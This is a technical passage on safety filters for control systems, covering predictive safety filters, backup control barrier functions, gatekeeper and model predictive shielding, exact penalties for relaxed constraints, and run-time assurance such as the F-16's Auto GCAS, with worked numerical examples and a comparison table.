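When the predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger can't find a full plan, it solves for shorter and shorter ones and finally switches to its terminal controller. It tries again for a full plan in every period, and finding one resets the length. A full plan of $N$ periods therefore covers $N$ periods, starting with the one in which the filter finds it. The wall robot's plan of 2, 1 and 0 m/s covers three periods, or 0.3 s.

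Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The plan covered 20 periods, or about one second. The terminal set contained slow states within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, and the terminal controller kept the motor off. A pendulum moving outward at the edge of that set leaves it but should stay within the permitted angles, which is why a full plan can cease to exist while the machine is still safe. The pendulum learned to swing up in eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without violating its limits.

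The algorithm responds to infeasibility rather than missed deadlines. It may not help a controller whose solver has just run out of time, because each shorter plan requires solving another optimization problem. If the model is exact, the controller can apply the stored inputs unchanged without solving another problem.

When the model has errors, a tracking policy must correct the stored inputs, using feedback to steer the machine back toward the old plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger use this policy only to prove that a shorter plan exists, and their algorithm never computes it. A controller that has to keep working through timeouts would need the policy in explicit form.

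Leaving room for these corrections also makes the filter more cautious. With the pendulum test's settings, the limits on the planned states shrink by 38% by the end of the plan. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability because it relies on a statistical bound on the model error.

*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) includes the stored plan in the filter's own QP. The QP chooses the current action, the changes to the plan, and how fast a pointer moves along it. The paper proves that leaving the plan unchanged, applying its current input, and advancing the pointer in real time always satisfies the constraints. The controller therefore has a feasible point before it starts the solver. If the pointer reaches the end of the plan, the machine is in a safe set where a backup controller can take over. In 100 trials of a wheeled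 robot among dense obstacles, the method never violated a safety constraint.

### Why a backup-CBF filter always has a feasible action

A backup controller is a fixed rule, such as full braking, that brings the machine to a small set of safe states and keeps it there. A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) treats a state as safe if the backup controller, starting immediately, would reach that set within a given time without violating a constraint.

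Take the car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a wall, with full braking at $a = 8$ m/s² as the backup. It would stop with

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

metres to spare. If $u$ is the acceleration that the controller chooses now, then $\dot h = -v(1+u/a)$, so the barrier condition becomes

$$u \ \le\ -a + \gamma\,\frac{a\,h}{v}.$$

At 20 m/s and 35 m from the wall, $h$ is 10 m. With γ = 1 per second, the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Full braking, $u=-a$, satisfies the condition whenever $h$ is nonnegative, and the system can find it without solving a QP.

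Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, write the constraints so that this holds for any backup controller. Let $u_b(x)$ be the backup input, and let $x_\tau$ be the state that the backup controller would reach after τ seconds. Their constraints on the predicted path have the form

$$c_\tau(x)^\top\big(u-u_b(x)\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(\max(h(x_\tau),0)\big),$$

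where $c_\tau$ measures how an action taken now would change $h$ at that later state, and α is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At $u=u_b(x)$ the left side is zero, and the right side is never positive. The constraint on the end of the path has the same structure, so the backup input satisfies all of them.

At the start of each period, a program can load the backup input as the next command before starting the solver. If the solver returns a result in time and it passes a feasibility check, the program sends that result instead. Otherwise, the motors receive the backup input, which keeps the machine in the safe set for as long as the failure lasts.

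A feasible QP does not prove that the machine is safe, though. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 20 m from the wall, Uzun and Daş's formula still permits full braking, but the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The backup input is safe only if the car starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works.

The prediction also has to be long enough for the manoeuvre. Uzun and Daş simulated a quadrotor descending through a narrow slot toward a goal at height zero, with a backup controller that returns it to a hover at 12 m. A standard backup-CBF filter stopped the descent at 8.64 m with a 5 s prediction and at 5.04 m with 7.5 s. With 10 s, the quadrotor reached the goal. It also reached the goal with 5 s when Uzun and Daş stored regions from which the backup controller is known to succeed, because the prediction could then end in one of those regions. The shorter prediction took a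 median of 1.2 ms to compute, compared with 2.5 ms for the longer one.

### When to switch to the backup controller

Other filters simulate the nominal controller, which may be a neural network, followed by the backup controller, and check the resulting path instead of solving an optimization problem.

Model predictive shielding checks whether the machine could safely follow the nominal controller for one more update interval and then switch to the backup. If so, it accepts the nominal action. The machine then ends the interval in a state from which the backup has already passed the check, so the controller can switch to it immediately if the next check fails or arrives late.

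The gatekeeper method tries many times for switching to the backup and selects the latest safe one. This helps when the backup is blocked now but will be available a little later. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and in every state where a backup-CBF filter leaves the action unchanged throughout a neighbourhood of that state.

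Kim and colleagues compared the three approaches in the corridor and in a motorway simulation, with five trials in each:

| Filter | Corridor: nominal action kept | Corridor: goal reached | Corridor: mean time (ms) | Motorway: nominal action kept | Motorway: mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.3 | 60.8% | 27.9 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 | 67.5% | 2.6 |
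| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 | 100% | 3.6 |
| gatekeeper, checks in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.3 | 100% | 3.0 |

In the corridor, the backup-CBF filter and model predictive shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The robot stayed safe but never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then left. On the motorway, the first two filters commanded a lane change although the car's own lane was clear.

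A late switching time also protects against missed deadlines. In the corridor, the gatekeeper method updated every 0.1 s and its certified switching time averaged 6 s, so an average certificate could have covered 60 missed updates if the simulation was accurate. That requirement is demanding for a network that reacts to camera images, because the simulator would have to predict what the camera will see. The obstacle also has to move as predicted.

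Gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding unless its search extends far enough ahead and covers enough switching times. All three filters intervene earlier than necessary if the backup controller brakes too weakly or takes a poor escape route.

### What remains after relaxing a constraint

If no action satisfies all the constraints, a filter can still return one by letting some of them bend. Engineers add a slack variable $s \ge 0$ to the limit and penalize it in the cost. For the wall robot at half a metre with a proposal of 2 m/s, the problem becomes

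$$\min_{u,\,s\ge0}\ (u-2)^2 + p\,s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad u \le 0.5 + s .$$

Its solution is $u = 0.5 + 1.5/(1+p)$. Even with a penalty weight of $p = 100$, the robot drives at 0.515 m/s, although it could have driven at 0.5 m/s. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for a tiny violation, so the solution always includes one when the limit is binding. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the same effect on a one-variable problem.

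Replacing $p\,s^2$ with $p\,s$ removes the effect if $p$ is large enough. For a proposal of 2 m/s, any weight $p$ of at least 3 gives exactly 0.5 m/s. This penalty is called exact because the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. In general, the weight must be at least as large as the multiplier of the original constraint.

That multiplier depends on the network's proposal. If the network proposes 10 m/s, the multiplier is 19, so with a weight of 10 the robot drives at 5 m/s, ten times the limit. Clipping the proposal to the robot's top speed before filtering it puts a bound on the multiplier. If the top speed is 2 m/s, a weight of 4 is enough anywhere in front of the wall.

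Xie and colleagues solve three problems in sequence, which avoids having to choose weights. They first minimize the violation of the barrier condition. Keeping that violation fixed, they then minimize the violation of a stability condition, and finally find the action closest to the nominal one. An unsafe nominal action therefore can't increase the barrier violation, but all three problems must be solved within one control period.

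Relaxing the wrong quantity can be dangerous. One existing filter lets the solver change the decay rate in the barrier condition, which becomes

$$\dot h \ge -\omega\gamma h,$$

with ω as an extra variable. If a car starts too close to the one in front, $h$ is negative, and a positive ω requires the gap to recover. The solver can escape this requirement by making ω negative, which allows $h$ to fall further. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the car speeds up and collides.

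Once a constraint is soft, the layer can always find an action within the actuator limits, provided the solver finishes. The original safety guarantee holds only where the original problem is feasible, the penalty is exact and the solver converges. Elsewhere, the penalty discourages violations but sets no fixed limit on their size.

### Returning to safety after a violation

A relaxed predictive filter should also bring the machine back within its constraints. The simplest design solves two optimization problems in sequence. The first finds a plan with the smallest total constraint violation. The second keeps those violations fixed and finds the action closest to the network's proposal. When the original filter has a solution, this design returns the same action.

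Outside that region, though, the machine may never recover. Suppose a car is partly across a forbidden line and must move further across before it can turn around. If the plan covers only a short time, standing still may cause less total violation than leaving. The controller then chooses to stand still in every period, and the car never leaves.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, prevent this with two changes. They make the constraints slightly stricter further along the plan and put a barrier function with a large penalty weight on the last state. The smallest total penalty then acts as a barrier function itself. It is zero where the machine has a plan without violations. Elsewhere in the region the theory covers, it is guaranteed to fall from one period to the next, so the machine converges back to the states where the original filter works.

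The actuator limits remain hard, but the machine may violate its state constraints on the way back, and convergence alone doesn't limit how long the return takes. The method is designed for unexpected disturbances and unsafe starting states, and it still requires the computer to solve both problems on time. The problem that finds the smallest violation depends only on the state, so the computer can solve it while the network is calculating its proposal. Its solution also provides a feasible warm start for the second problem.

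### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers have long used a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. In its Simplex form, a complex controller that nobody has fully verified flies the aircraft. A monitor checks for imminent violations, and switching logic transfers control to a simpler backup controller when necessary. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switching logic and the backup, and need not repeat this work whenever the main controller changes.

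In Auto GCAS, the main controller is a human pilot. The system continually predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, would meet the terrain. The F-16 rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 this saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

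The designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. One false climb could lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until a further delay of less than 1.5 seconds would make the recovery just scrape the ground.

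Such a late intervention leaves little time for computing. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet per second, so it would have lost at least another 90 feet if the monitor had responded a tenth of a second late. The monitor therefore needs its own deadline, and the switching condition has to include the worst-case delay. Suppose a car at 20 m/s checks its distance every 0.1 s and the check takes up to 0.05 s. The car can travel 3 m before the brakes receive the command, so the monitor has to act at 28 m instead of 25 m.

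The monitor can also crash or stop responding. Components regularly send "heartbeat" signals to show that they are running, and Hobbs and colleagues list a missing heartbeat among the faults that software should check for. A separate timer can track the monitor's heartbeat and switch to the backup command when the heartbeat stops. This works only if the backup command is available without the monitor.

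The switching logic must also include a rule for when the backup returns control. An immediate return can make the system alternate rapidly between controllers, which wears out actuators. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control for a fixed time or until a person resets them. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that don't need a verified backup controller. These systems accept a proposed backup path from any source, check it, and store the last path that passed. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the stored path, much as in the method of Hose and colleagues.

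### Can any fallback be safe in every situation?

No single action can be safe in every situation. Braking protects the robot in front of the wall but leads to a collision in the corridor. A sudden climb can save a diving aircraft but is dangerous during aerial refuelling, when Auto GCAS is not allowed to activate.

This is a good argument against a fixed default, but a fallback can depend on the situation. The filter can compute a fallback for the current state and accept a new action only if a fallback will still exist afterwards. When the solver fails, the controller already has one that suits its surroundings. The robot in the corridor, for example, could drive to the pocket.

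The guarantee holds only if the predictions behind the backup are accurate enough. A person may step into the escape route, or a gust may push the machine off its plan. Numerow and colleagues' result for consecutive failures shows how quickly the tolerable disturbance shrinks the longer a machine follows an old plan. A faulty sensor can also give wrong data to the main controller and the backup at the same time.

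Fallbacks are routine in some tests. In the corridor simulation, model predictive shielding used its backup controller about 45% of the time and gatekeeper 12.5%. In Numerow and colleagues' test with physical race cars, the cars needed their stored plan in only about 2% of periods, always because the solver had not converged. That test did not include late answers, which a busier computer might produce.
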